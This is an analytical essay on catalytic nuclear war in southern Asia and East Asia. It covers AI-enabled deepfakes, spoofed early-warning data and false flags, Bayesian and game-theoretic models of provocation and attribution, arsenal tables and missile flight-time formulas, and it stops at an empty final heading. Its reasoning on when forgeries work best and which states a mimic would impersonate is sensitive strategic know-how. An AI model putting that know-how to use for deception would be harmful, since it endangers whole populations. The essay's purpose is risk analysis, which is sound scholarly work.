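# AI and catalytic nuclear risk in the China–India–Pakistan and East Asian triangles

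## What catalytic war is, and who faces whom in Asia

A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two other states. The third party may be a state or a non-state group, such as a militant organisation or a team of hackers. The idea dates from the Cold War, when strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might provoke the United States and the Soviet Union into attacking each other. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and emerges unchanged. No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the possibility because it gives outsiders easier ways to deceive a government and creates new ways for governments to misread what they see. Much of the concern is about the triangle of China, India and Pakistan, and about East Asia, where the forces of China, North Korea, Russia and the United States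 meet.

A false news story in 2016 gives a simple example of the pattern. A website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry exposed the story as false. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, recounts the exchange in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. If the exchange had led to fighting, neither country would have started the quarrel. The episode is weak evidence of danger, because a tweet is much less serious than a nuclear alert and the two states share no border, but it shows that a fabricated report can provoke a minister into making a public nuclear threat.

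### Catalysis, accident and inadvertence

In the Cold War version of the idea, a third party starts the war deliberately. The American strategist Herman Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, warned that the spread of nuclear weapons would let many nations "touch off a war between two other powers for purposes of their own". He imagined a country that loses two cities to missiles from submarines and cannot tell whose submarines they were. The real attacker runs less risk if one of the victim's enemies is the obvious suspect. Kahn also described a related trick, the "arranged accident", in which a large power fakes a missile launch by a small one and then attacks the small power as if in reply. The war that follows is not catalytic, because only two parties are involved.

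Four routes to war can look alike at the start. Suppose officers in one country see missiles on their screens that appear to be rising from a neighbour's territory. If an outside power planted the image to make the two neighbours fight, it has attempted deliberate catalysis. If the outside power only test-fired its own missile and the officers mistook where it came from, any resulting war would be unintended catalysis, because a third party's action started it without anyone planning it. If no outsider was involved, and a faulty component produced the image or a rogue commander really did fire, the result would be accidental war. Inadvertent war can start without an outsider or a fault, when each neighbour moves its launchers out of their shelters as a precaution, mistakes the other's move for preparation to attack, and escalates until they are in a war that neither intended.

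The officers at the screen cannot easily tell which of these they are seeing. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, an intrusion or a deception. A false flag is an operation disguised as someone else's so that others will blame the wrong party.

Most writing on escalation uses categories that leave the third party out. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer divide escalation into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. A state escalates inadvertently when it fails to foresee that its action will cross a rival's threshold, and accidentally when the escalation comes from a mistaken or unauthorised act. These categories describe how two rivals get from a crisis to a nuclear exchange, while catalysis concerns who began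 the crisis. The two can therefore combine. An outsider's forgery might lead one state to launch a quite deliberate pre-emptive strike, or it might start a spiral of precautions that neither side controls. (Older texts need some care here: Kahn used "inadvertent war" for the mistakes and unauthorised acts that later writers call accidental.)

Thomas Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) gave the reason for studying these routes together. Schelling argued that accidents trigger decisions, and that the decisions, rather than the accidents, cause wars. He grouped third-party mischief with false alarms and mechanical failures because each is dangerous only when a government believes it will suffer far more by waiting than by striking at once. On this view, a forged warning is harmless to a government that can safely wait and check it.

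In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) reserves the term for a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, and concedes that many people had considered the idea unworkable. The broader sense, which also includes conventional war, suits Asia better because a conventional war there can reach nuclear forces within days. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, from the newest SIPRI Yearbook, that when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, Indian strikes hit air and missile bases to which analysts assign nuclear missions.

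In a catalytic war, an outsider sets two others fighting. Readers often confuse this with a "catalytic posture", Vipin Narang's term in *Posturing for Peace?* (2010) for the posture of a regional power that holds nuclear weapons mainly so that, in a dire emergency, the prospect of their use will bring a powerful patron to its aid. A state with this posture is already in the quarrel and wants an outsider to come in on its side.

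Much of the confusion arises because Pakistan comes up in both discussions. Andrew Coe, reviewing Narang's later book in McAllister, Coe and colleagues (2015), *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*, notes that the United States intervened effectively in every crisis Pakistan faced between 1986 and 1991. Narang dates Pakistan's move away from the catalytic posture to 1998, when it adopted "asymmetric escalation", the threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The Observer Research Foundation (2025), an Indian think tank, still applied the catalytic label to nuclear threats by Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, which it saw as an attempt to get the United States to press India.

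### China, India and Pakistan

Analysts had paired the two regions before AI entered the discussion. A 2008 RAND study of escalation, whose abstract appeared in Small Wars Journal, was based on two expert exercises, one on a conflict between China and the United States over Taiwan and the other on a collapse of Pakistan's government. The choice of scenarios reflects what concerned American planners, not necessarily where war is most likely.

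A nuclear triangle is a set of three nuclear-armed states, or groups of allies, in which one's actions toward a second affect the security of the third. China, India and Pakistan fit this description closely. Manpreet Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, describes who deters whom. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to deter India's stronger conventional forces. India promises nuclear retaliation to deter both neighbours. China's build-up is mainly a response to the United States, but it also affects India's security.

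India's Agni-5 missile has a range of about 5,000 kilometres, which makes most sense against China. India tested it with several independently targetable warheads in March 2024, and to a Pakistani planner, extra Indian warheads are a danger whatever their intended target. Kristensen and Korda judge that India's newer long-range weapons appear to be for China, but that the rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences Indian planning. Pakistan tested its own multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, in 2017, seven years before the Indian test, so a single chain of cause and effect from Washington to Beijing, New Delhi and Islamabad is too simple an account.

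China and Pakistan are partners. According to Sethi, Pakistan has received nuclear and missile help from China and regards it as a friendly power, while India regards China with suspicion. An Indian government in a crisis with one of them has to consider what the other will do. South Asian Voices' *Enhancing Deterrence Stability on the Subcontinent* calls this position a "strategic trilemma". It also notes that outsiders have often helped keep crises between India and Pakistan limited, which discussions of catalysis tend to neglect.

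Both of India's disputed frontiers can produce incidents. India and China have never agreed on a boundary, and each accuses the other of putting troops on its land. Neither government made nuclear threats during their last major standoff, which began in 2020. The Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, is better defined, but militant attacks across it are the most frequent trigger of crises. Sethi, an Indian analyst, says Pakistan sponsors those attacks, which Pakistan denies.

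This disagreement matters because a war that follows a militant attack is catalytic if the group acted alone but not if Pakistan's army directed it. In the second case, the attack is Pakistan's own move against India, and there is no third party. An Indian cabinet has to decide whether Pakistan's army was behind the attack while evidence is still coming in, and a group that wants a war has a strong reason to make itself look like an arm of the Pakistani state.

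### East Asia

East Asia has four nuclear-armed states, one more than the China–India–Pakistan triangle, and most of the hostility is between the United States and the other three. The United States is at odds with China over Taiwan and confronts North Korea on the Korean peninsula. Its quarrel with Russia centres on Europe, but Russia also has nuclear forces in East Asia. Kristensen and Korda note a strategic bomber base in the Amur region and the transfer of a new ballistic-missile submarine to the Pacific Fleet in 2025. Russia and North Korea have also fought together against Ukraine, in one of the six armed conflicts between states that SIPRI (2026) counted in 2025, twice as many as the year before.

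Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons, but any of them could start a crisis or widen one. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States and live under its nuclear umbrella, meaning they rely on the prospect of American nuclear use to deter attacks. Taiwan, which China claims, has no such treaty, and Washington has long left open whether it would fight for the island. A South Korean reprisal for North Korean shelling could draw in American forces and then Chinese ones. The third party's own territory would then be the battlefield, so it would not emerge unharmed, as a catalyst does from a chemical reaction.

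"Triangle" is therefore a simplification in East Asia. The region can be divided into three groups (the United States and its allies, China, and Russia with North Korea), but this hides members who might act on their own. Southern Asia has two pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, India with Pakistan and India with China, and in each case only one other member of the triangle could act as the catalyst. In East Asia, the United States forms a hostile pair with each of the other three nuclear powers, and each pair leaves five other parties that could be the catalyst. That makes fifteen combinations, compared with two in southern Asia. Many of the fifteen are far-fetched, and non-state groups would add to both totals, so this rough count measures complexity and doesn't show how likely any combination is.

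The political disputes behind these rivalries are no closer to being settled. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the arms control of the superpower era can be rebuilt for three nuclear "peers" with open disputes in several regions. It thinks those disputes probably can't be resolved.

### Arsenals and declared doctrines

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. A military stockpile excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

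| State | Military stockpile | Of which deployed | Declared doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Reserves the option of first use against a broad range of nuclear and non-nuclear threats |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Reserves first use; a revision of November 2024 appears to widen the circumstances |
| China | 620 | 34 | No first use, a pledge it repeated in November 2025 |
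| India | 190 | 12 | No first use, with an exception for chemical or biological attack |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | No such pledge; "full-spectrum deterrence", from the battlefield to cities |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | A law of September 2022 permits first use, including when an attack on the leadership seems imminent |

The figures for the smaller arsenals are less certain than they appear. Kristensen and Korda attach considerable uncertainty to their estimates of China's and India's deployed warheads, and they think North Korea has enough fissile material for at least 90 weapons. The American and Russian totals are global, so they overstate what either country would commit to Asia. Over the year, the estimates rose by about 20 warheads for China and ten each for India and North Korea, while Pakistan's stayed level.

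These are very unequal rivalries. The United States has about sixty times as many warheads as North Korea, and China more than three times as many as India. Most deterrence theory grew out of the contest between two superpowers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions that it has clear limits when applied to asymmetric pairs.

Declared doctrine affects what a catalyst would have to fake. China and India say they would not use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, and Sethi credits this shared position with keeping their border crises free of nuclear threats. Pakistan, North Korea, Russia and the United States make no such promise, so a convincing false report of a conventional offensive could be enough to make them consider nuclear use. India's policy leaves a narrower opening. As Business Standard explains, India widened it to allow nuclear retaliation for chemical and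 biological attacks, and a non-state group might stage such an attack and leave Pakistan to take the blame. This all assumes that governments believe one another's pledges, and China's has come under more doubt as it appears to move towards launch on warning, which means firing before an incoming attack lands.

Dual-capable systems, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, add to the ambiguity. Only China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia field dual-capable missiles. A government that correctly detects one in flight still cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear.

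### Where AI enters

AI could affect a crisis among these states at six points.

- Pattern-recognition software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) sorts satellite images and other sensor data, and may help one side to find another's mobile missile launchers.
- In early warning, machine learning can help to judge whether radar and satellite signals show a missile attack, so an error or tampering there could produce a false alarm.
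- Decision-support systems condense information and recommend action, and the SIPRI paper cautions that an opaque recommendation may bias a commander towards acting.
- Autonomous vehicles can search or attack without a steady link to an operator, and Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly work this way.
- In cyber operations, AI can help an intruder to enter warning or command networks and plant false data in them.
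- Synthetic media, meaning audio, images and video that AI generates, could show generals plotting an attack that nobody has planned.

An outsider could use cyber operations and synthetic media. These tools are the main change since Kahn's day, when the anonymous attacker needed its own nuclear missiles. ISR, early warning, decision support and autonomous vehicles belong mostly to the two rivals. They affect whether a deception succeeds, but they can also generate a false signal without an outsider, in which case any war would be accidental or inadvertent.

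Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors and links through which governments order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems. They assume it is used mainly for supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, and not for launch authority, targeting or crisis decisions. Secrecy in all the nuclear-armed states makes it difficult to check this assumption or establish how far AI has entered NC3.

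## How a third party could start a war between two others: the theory

### The Cold War idea and its critics

*A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in the same year as Kahn's warning, examined the idea at length. Four states then had nuclear weapons. Governments were worrying about what would happen as that number rose, which was known as the "Nth country problem", and each new nuclear state was another possible catalyst.

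Many strategists thought that deliberate catalysis could not work. The catalyst needed a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it unseen, and Johnson writes in his Modern War Institute essay that people have discounted the idea because terrorists are so unlikely to obtain one. Edwards and colleagues (2017), writing about blame in cyber conflict, note that a massive nuclear strike is easy to trace to its source. A small power could not stage a massive strike, and the one or two missiles it could spare would puzzle the victim, because a superpower had no reason to open a war by destroying two cities and leaving its rival's forces intact. Kahn's anonymous submarines made the missiles hard to trace, but the attack still would not look sensible. The catalyst also had to be sure that neither victim would ever find out, since both would then have cause to destroy it.

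Hacking weakened some of these objections before AI came into the discussion. An intruder who puts a false attack on a warning screen needs no missile and can make the attack look as large as a real one. In a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, Futter quotes the Global Zero Commission on Nuclear Risk Reduction, which had asked whether outsiders could "spoof early warning networks" and so provoke an overreaction. The commission also asked whether hackers might send launch orders themselves, a form of hijacking that would work without deceiving any government.

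### Johnson's argument

Johnson's 2021 article takes up the idea of the forged warning and adds AI and psychology. His third parties include hackers hired by a government. Johnson argues that, for a group that wants nuclear destruction, setting off a chain of strike and counter-strike between two nuclear powers is becoming a more accessible alternative to acquiring a bomb or building a "dirty" one. In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), Johnson devotes a chapter to the subject and asks in its title whether this is a new Nth country problem. If it is, N has to include every actor with offensive AI good enough to set off such an exchange, as *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an admiring review of the book in Arms Control Today, concludes.

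According to Johnson, AI helps the catalyst in four ways. It makes forgeries cheaper, because software can now produce the audio, video or satellite image. It also lets more groups take part. Less sophisticated groups probably can't break into early-warning satellites and radars, but he expects AI to make this easier. AI adds speed, since a fake can spread faster than officials can check it. And it makes the catalyst's role easier to deny, because investigators already struggle to identify who is behind a cyberattack. Johnson wrote this when making a convincing fake video still took some skill, and forgeries have become cheaper since.

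The rest of the chain depends on the people who receive the forgery. Modern warning and command systems collect so much data that officers have trouble judging any one item, and the US Navy has reported that its systems already overload it with information. When overloaded, people fall back on fast, intuitive judgement, which psychologists call System 1 thinking. They tend to see what they expect to see (cognitive consistency), and in a crisis they expect the worst of a rival. They may also trust a computer's output because a computer produced it (automation bias). Johnson adds that people accept or reject a fake mainly according to their existing beliefs, so a crude forgery can succeed if it fits those beliefs.

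Johnson illustrates the chain with three invented cases. In one, hackers make each of two hostile states think the other is about to attack, and one strikes first. He calls this a "double-sided" catalytic attack. In another, someone floods social media with fake satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move. The country's rival cannot tell whether the images are real, and the rival's generals press for a strike. In the third, a deepfake, or synthetic video, shows a state's senior commanders plotting a surprise attack, and hired hackers leak it into the supposed target's AI-assisted intelligence system.

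All three stories give little detail on the last step, from believing the forgery to launching a strike. Johnson lists conditions that would make that step easier: compromised communications, forces on high alert, little time, and launch authority already delegated to commanders. But his forgeries leave very different amounts of time for checking. A video of plotting generals is easy to make, and a government that sees it can spend days checking it because no missile appears to be in flight. A false missile track leaves minutes, and planting one means breaking into some of the best-guarded networks in the world. The catalyst most able to force a hasty decision is therefore a capable state, which also has more to lose from exposure than a band of extremists.

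Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, classes catalytic escalation as "unintentional", alongside inadvertent and accidental escalation. The label fits the two states that end up fighting, since neither planned to, but it only sometimes fits the third party. In his example, an outsider disguises a cyber-operation against a state's nuclear command system, and the victim takes it for the prelude to a rival's first strike. The outsider triggers the escalation unintentionally, whereas the hackers with the deepfake are attempting deliberate catalysis.

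### When a provocation works

Johnson's argument leaves open why a government would do what a provocateur wants. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) offers an answer using a mathematical model of the hard case, in which everybody knows who the provocateur is. Two leaders, A and B, choose at the same time between an aggressive action, such as sending troops to a disputed border, and a peaceful one. Each leader's payoff depends on both choices.

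| | Rival is aggressive | Rival is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is aggressive** | −c | µ − c |
| **Leader is peaceful** | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's own cost of acting aggressively, which the rival does not know. The harm from staying peaceful while the rival is aggressive is d, and µ is the benefit of being aggressive towards a peaceful rival. If p is the chance that the rival will be aggressive, then choosing aggression over peace changes a leader's expected payoff by

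µ − c + (d − µ)p

and the leader chooses aggression whenever this is above zero.

Suppose d is 10, µ is 4, and a wary leader's c is 7, so the expression equals 6p − 3. This leader stays peaceful if the rival's chance of aggression is below one half and becomes aggressive if it is above. Economists call such choices strategic complements, because each side's aggression gives the other more reason to be aggressive. If d is instead 4 and µ is 10, the expression equals 3 − 6p, and the same leader is aggressive when the rival's chance of aggression is below one half and peaceful when it is above. The choices are then strategic substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström associate complements with the spiral of fear before the First World War, and substitutes with the 1930s, when a lack of deterrence emboldened Hitler.

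The provocateur in their model belongs to A's country, knows how A feels about fighting, and wants A to be aggressive and B peaceful. It can act only by sending a public message. If A is a committed hawk or would never choose war, a provocation would alarm B without changing what A does, so the provocateur stays silent. It provokes only when A is wavering. B understands this, and on seeing a provocation infers that A is wavering and about to turn aggressive. B therefore mobilises, unless B is one of the few leaders who would stay peaceful whatever happened. A expects B to mobilise and does the same, even though each would have preferred peace if the other had stayed peaceful.

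This works only if d is greater than µ, meaning the leaders' main fear is being caught out. If µ is greater, a more aggressive B would make A back down, which is the opposite of what the provocateur wants, and provocation has no effect. Where provocation does work, its absence also does harm, because B can then rule out that A is a waverer and so thinks A is more likely to be a hawk. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both leaders are worse off with a provocateur around, whether or not it acts.

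India and Pakistan are one of their main examples. They treat the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence agency, as the sponsor of the militants who attacked India's parliament in 2001 and Mumbai in 2008. They reason that such attacks were moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, because the ISI would have had no need to provoke anyone if it thought those leaders were already set on fighting over Kashmir. After Mumbai, Indian officials did distinguish between the ISI and Pakistan's civilian government.

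The result applies only partly to an outsider of the kind Kahn feared. The model's provocateur wants its own side to come out ahead, and B can learn something from its message because the provocateur sometimes has reason to stay silent. An outsider who only wanted both states to fight would provoke them at every opportunity, whatever A's disposition. B could then infer nothing about A from the provocation, and both leaders could disregard it. Baliga and Sjöström use the same logic to prove that a known pacifist has no influence when the leaders' choices are complements. An outsider known to want war must therefore pass for somebody else or do enough physical damage to change the stakes. Baliga and Sjöström observe in their conclusion that provocateurs gain power when their acts appear to come from a country's highest leaders.

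David Fromkin objected in 1975 that terrorism can always fail, because its victims can refuse to respond as the terrorists wish. Baliga and Sjöström give several reasons why refusing is hard. A leader who holds back alone risks the loss d. An appeal to the rival to stay calm proves nothing, since a leader who planned to attack would make the same appeal. Holding back can also make a leader look weak. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly over his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran. If looking tough is worth more to leader B than d − µ (6 in the example above), then under some technical conditions a provocation always works on a wavering A. The leaders can't agree afterwards on a calmer course, because one of them would break the agreement.

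Foreign hackers will usually know less about a leader's mood than the leader's own intelligence service. Baliga and Sjöström also consider, less formally, an ill-informed provocateur, and find that provocation is more likely to benefit the provocateur when tension is already high. When tension is low, it may provoke B but leave A peaceful, which is the outcome the provocateur likes least.

### Hiding behind the likeliest suspect

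Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment uses the term "false flag" only when an attacker impersonates a real party, because the victim may then retaliate against that party, whereas an invented online identity only hides the attacker.

A second model, in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), deals with how a victim should respond when it cannot be sure who struck. One defender faces several possible attackers, at most one of which gets the chance to strike. The defender sees some evidence and decides whom, if anyone, to hit back. It may perceive an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong party (misidentification). It gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one.

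A rational defender works out guilt by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Give each suspect a weight, w, equal to how often that suspect attacks multiplied by how often its attacks leave evidence of this kind. Give false alarms a weight in the same way. For suspect 1 out of n,

chance of guilt = w₁ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + w for false alarms)

The defender retaliates if this chance is high enough to justify the risk of a mistake.

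Because the weights are shares of a total, a change in one suspect's behaviour changes everyone else's incentives. If North Korea starts attacking more often, its weight rises, so after any attack the defender suspects North Korea more and all others less. The others then face less risk of punishment and attack more. Baliga and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. They point to Russian military intelligence, which according to American officials used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, warns that a United States fixed on China and Russia would tempt other adversaries to attack and risk retaliating against the wrong party.

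A mimic prefers to impersonate a state that attacks often and is easy to imitate. It also prefers a state whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence seldom points to such a state by mistake, and so the defender believes it. Among the countries in the two Asian regions, North Korea and China have the reputation that a mimic would look for in cyberspace. Baliga and colleagues quote the security scholars Peter Singer and Allan Friedman on the temptation to route attacks through Chinese computers.

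Better detection can make attacks more likely. Baliga and colleagues show this with an invented example in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it fails to detect a third of all attacks. When it does detect one, one kind of evidence makes it 76% likely that Israel was responsible, and another kind makes it certain that Saudi Arabia was, so Iran retaliates in both cases. Fear of retaliation restrains both countries, and the overall chance of an attack is about 43%.

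Now Iran's sensors improve and detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt becomes ambiguous (the probability that Saudi Arabia is responsible falls to 38%), so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia, safe from punishment, attacks whenever it can. This makes the evidence against Israel less reliable too. The probability that Israel is responsible falls to about 62%, and Iran stops retaliating altogether. With neither country deterred, both attack at every opportunity, and the probability of an attack rises to 67%.

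Deterrence gets stronger if the defender catches more attacks of all kinds and identifies the attacker as well as it did before. Fewer false alarms also strengthen it, but too much emphasis on certainty can weaken it. In another of their examples, American analysts learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They then hesitate when an attack lacks the snippet, though they would once have retaliated, and North Korea's attack rate rises from one in four to one in three. These findings matter for AI tools that search networks for intrusions, because a tool may be very good at detecting intruders but poor at identifying them.

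Two features of the model limit how well it applies to catalytic war. First, a defender that is unsure who attacked it mostly holds back, which is how the mimic escapes punishment. Second, the attackers don't care what happens to one another, whereas a catalyst wants the defender to strike the state it is impersonating. Adding that preference to the model would give the mimic a stronger motive but would not make the defender more willing to strike. That would require the defender to believe that waiting is dangerous.

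### Why a forgery works best in a crisis

Suppose that state A's sensors report an attack by its rival, B. Either B really attacked, an outsider C made it look as though B had, or the sensors failed. In calm times, an attack by B is very unlikely, a forgery is somewhat more likely, and a sensor fault is the most likely explanation, so A might give them illustrative weights of 1, 5 and 20. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B attacked is then 1 in 26, or about 4%. In a crisis, A has good reason to think an attack by B is much more likely. If the weight on an attack by B rises to 50 and the others stay the same, the probability is 50 in 75, or about 67%.

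A would blame a forged report on a broken sensor in a quiet month, but the same report looks more likely true than false in a tense one, so a forger does best to wait for a crisis that others have begun. Baliga and Sjöström reached a similar conclusion about ill-informed provocateurs by a different route. Waiting for a crisis also changes the picture of a catalyst somewhat, since the outsider then supplies the last push in an existing quarrel.

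Changing the weights shows what else matters.

| Situation | B attacked | C posed as B | Sensors failed | Chance that B is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 5 | 20 | 4% |
| Crisis | 50 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| Crisis, and A expects forgers to exploit it | 50 | 50 | 20 | 42% |
| Crisis, with sensors that fail a tenth as often | 50 | 5 | 2 | 88% |
| Crisis, and a separate sensor sees nothing | 5 | 5 | 20 | 17% |

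A government that knows forgers prefer crises should raise C's weight as well as B's, and that alone brings the probability below one half. More reliable sensors produce fewer false alarms, but they also make a forged alarm more convincing because they remove the innocent explanation for it. The most useful change in the table is the last, in which A checks a second sensor that would miss only one real attack in ten. If that sensor shows no attack, the chance that B is guilty falls from 67% to 17%. The calculation assumes that C has broken into only one of the two systems, and it would not hold if C had broken into both.

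Even a 67% probability that B is guilty need not lead to a strike. Let L be the extra harm that A suffers by waiting if the attack is real, and M the harm of striking if it is not. Striking is better only when the odds that B is guilty are greater than M ÷ L. At 4% the odds are 1 to 25, so L would have to be more than 25 times M. At 67% they are 2 to 1, so L need only be more than half of M. A state whose forces can survive a first strike loses little by waiting, so its L is small, while M is the harm of a nuclear war begun by mistake. L is much larger for a state that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the next few minutes. This arithmetic leads to Schelling's point that a false alarm is dangerous only to a government that dare not wait.

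### Waiting, exposure and better attribution

Critics of the catalytic argument can say that governments usually do wait before retaliating. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for a break-in to its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues cite this as a case of misidentification, and the false lead did get a strike team deployed, but critics can also cite it because the investigation identified the real hackers.

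Johnson replies that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about a rival and so are less likely to insist on careful attribution. He mentions the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack. The example is better evidence that leaders under stress will believe a false warning than that they will act on one, since no American strike followed.

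Forgers also risk exposure, and the risk may be larger than technical evidence alone would suggest. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, notes that intelligence services can draw on information beyond the forensic traces of a hack. It adds that false flags often serve a different purpose, which is to make the public doubt the official attribution and so weaken the political will to respond. Such operations are common and make retaliation less likely, which is a reason to be cautious about treating every false flag in cyberspace as a rehearsal for catalytic war.

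Exposing a forgery helps only if it happens in time. Johnson grants that defensive AI might reveal a fake before it does serious harm, and that the suspected state might reassure its rival through diplomats or a private channel. He also suggests that governments could use social media to check their threat assessments and spread accurate information. But he doubts that these measures would work fast enough, because neither people nor software can easily stop a fake once it has gone viral. This concern applies more to public opinion than to a nuclear command. A president can disbelieve a video that millions of citizens accept, although the president may then suffer for looking weak, as Baliga and Sjöström describe.

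AI also helps the defence. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, calls it a "double-edged sword" because it can spot unusual network behaviour and find malicious code, but can also help an attacker find unknown flaws or feed realistic false data to a detection system. He does not claim to know which effect will be larger. The 2020 model suggests that this depends on the task. Tools that reduce false alarms should strengthen deterrence, while tools that detect more intrusions but mistake one attacker for another could weaken it.

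Scholars disagree about whether uncertainty makes governments strike early or hold back. Schneider (2026) thinks they have underrated the importance of how a country's command network is structured. A network that routes everything through a few central nodes is efficient, but an attack on those nodes can give a government an incentive to escalate deliberately. Complex networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions raise the risk of inadvertent escalation and accidental use. She considers cyberattacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decisions the most dangerous kind. If she is right, exposing a forgery does not end the danger, because officers who learn that an intruder has been altering their data may also doubt true reports, including one that shows a rival standing down.

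Johnson himself has partly moved away from the idea of a third party that deliberately provokes a war. His 2022 essay includes a fictional war between China and the United States that begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. Deepfakes and false-flag operations worsen the crisis. Each side's AI adviser then interprets the other side's precautions as preparations for attack, and the two countries exchange nuclear strikes within about an hour and a half of the collision. If Taiwan is treated as the third party, this is a case of unintended catalysis.

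Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, retells the story over a longer period of 48 hours, without the deepfakes and false flags. AI systems on both sides misread routine manoeuvres, and commanders cannot keep up with the recommendations. In a second scenario, China plans to invade Taiwan, and the crisis escalates when an American ship's AI mistakes a reconnaissance flight by drones for an attack. The danger in both scenarios comes from the speed and opacity of the AI systems. Such a war requires fewer things to go wrong than the one Johnson described in 2021, because nobody has to break into a network, fool two governments and escape detection. Like the earlier scenarios, these are fictional accounts of how a war might happen and are not evidence of how likely it is.

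## Missile flight times and the time left to decide

A government can act on a false warning only until it learns that the warning is false. For a warning of missile attack, that takes at most the missile's flight time. Writers on both regions tend to treat short flight times as dangerous in themselves, and the Pakistani analyst Saima Aman Sial, among others, has made this argument for South Asia. Flight times are easy to estimate, but it is harder to predict what a government would do in that time.

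### How long a missile takes

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or so and then coasts, like a thrown stone. Suppose it starts to coast at speed v and at 45 degrees, the angle that gives the greatest range for a given speed, over flat ground and with no air in the way. Its upward speed is v/√2. Gravity, g, stops the climb after (v/√2)/g seconds and takes just as long to bring the missile down, so the flight lasts T = √2·v/g. Meanwhile the missile moves forward at v/√2 and lands at a distance R = v²/g. Eliminating v gives

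T ≈ √(2R/g)

With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, a flight of 200 kilometres takes 202 seconds, or 3.4 minutes. A flight of 600 kilometres takes 5.8 minutes, and one of 2,000 kilometres takes 10.6 minutes. Flight time grows with the square root of distance, so ten times the distance takes only about three times as long.

These figures are too low for two reasons. The missile starts from rest, and if it accelerates steadily for 60 to 90 seconds, it arrives 30 to 45 seconds later than one that had full speed from the start. The Earth also curves away beneath the missile, which increases the calculated coasting time by about 10% at 2,000 kilometres and 36% at 11,000.

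NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation, estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and that India's short-range Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. In *Early Warning in South Asia* (2003), the physicists Zia Mian, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana also considered faster paths. Scientific American reports their finding that a missile fired on a low trajectory, for example from a Pakistani air base, could reach New Delhi in as little as five minutes.

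A low or "depressed" trajectory shortens the flight but uses more fuel. For a launch angle θ, the formula becomes T = √(2R·tan θ/g). Launching at 30 degrees instead of 45 makes the flight about a quarter shorter and requires about 7% more speed. A missile travelling 600 kilometres then coasts for 4.4 minutes, and powered flight brings the total to about five minutes.

CISS, a Pakistani research centre, describes India and Pakistan as less than three minutes apart, which is harder to match with the formula's result of about 160 kilometres for a three-minute flight on the efficient path. A missile launched from just across the border could hit Lahore or an Indian base near the border in that time, but the two capitals are nearly 700 kilometres apart.

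Cruise missiles are powered throughout their flight, so the formula doesn't apply to them. According to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, India's supersonic BrahMos would reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles would take ten to fifteen to reach India. A slower missile doesn't necessarily give more warning. South Asian Voices' *Launching an Expanded Missile Flight Test Notification Regime* points out that cruise missiles are less visible on radar than ballistic missiles and harder to track in flight, so defenders may detect one late or not at all.

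### What is left for a decision

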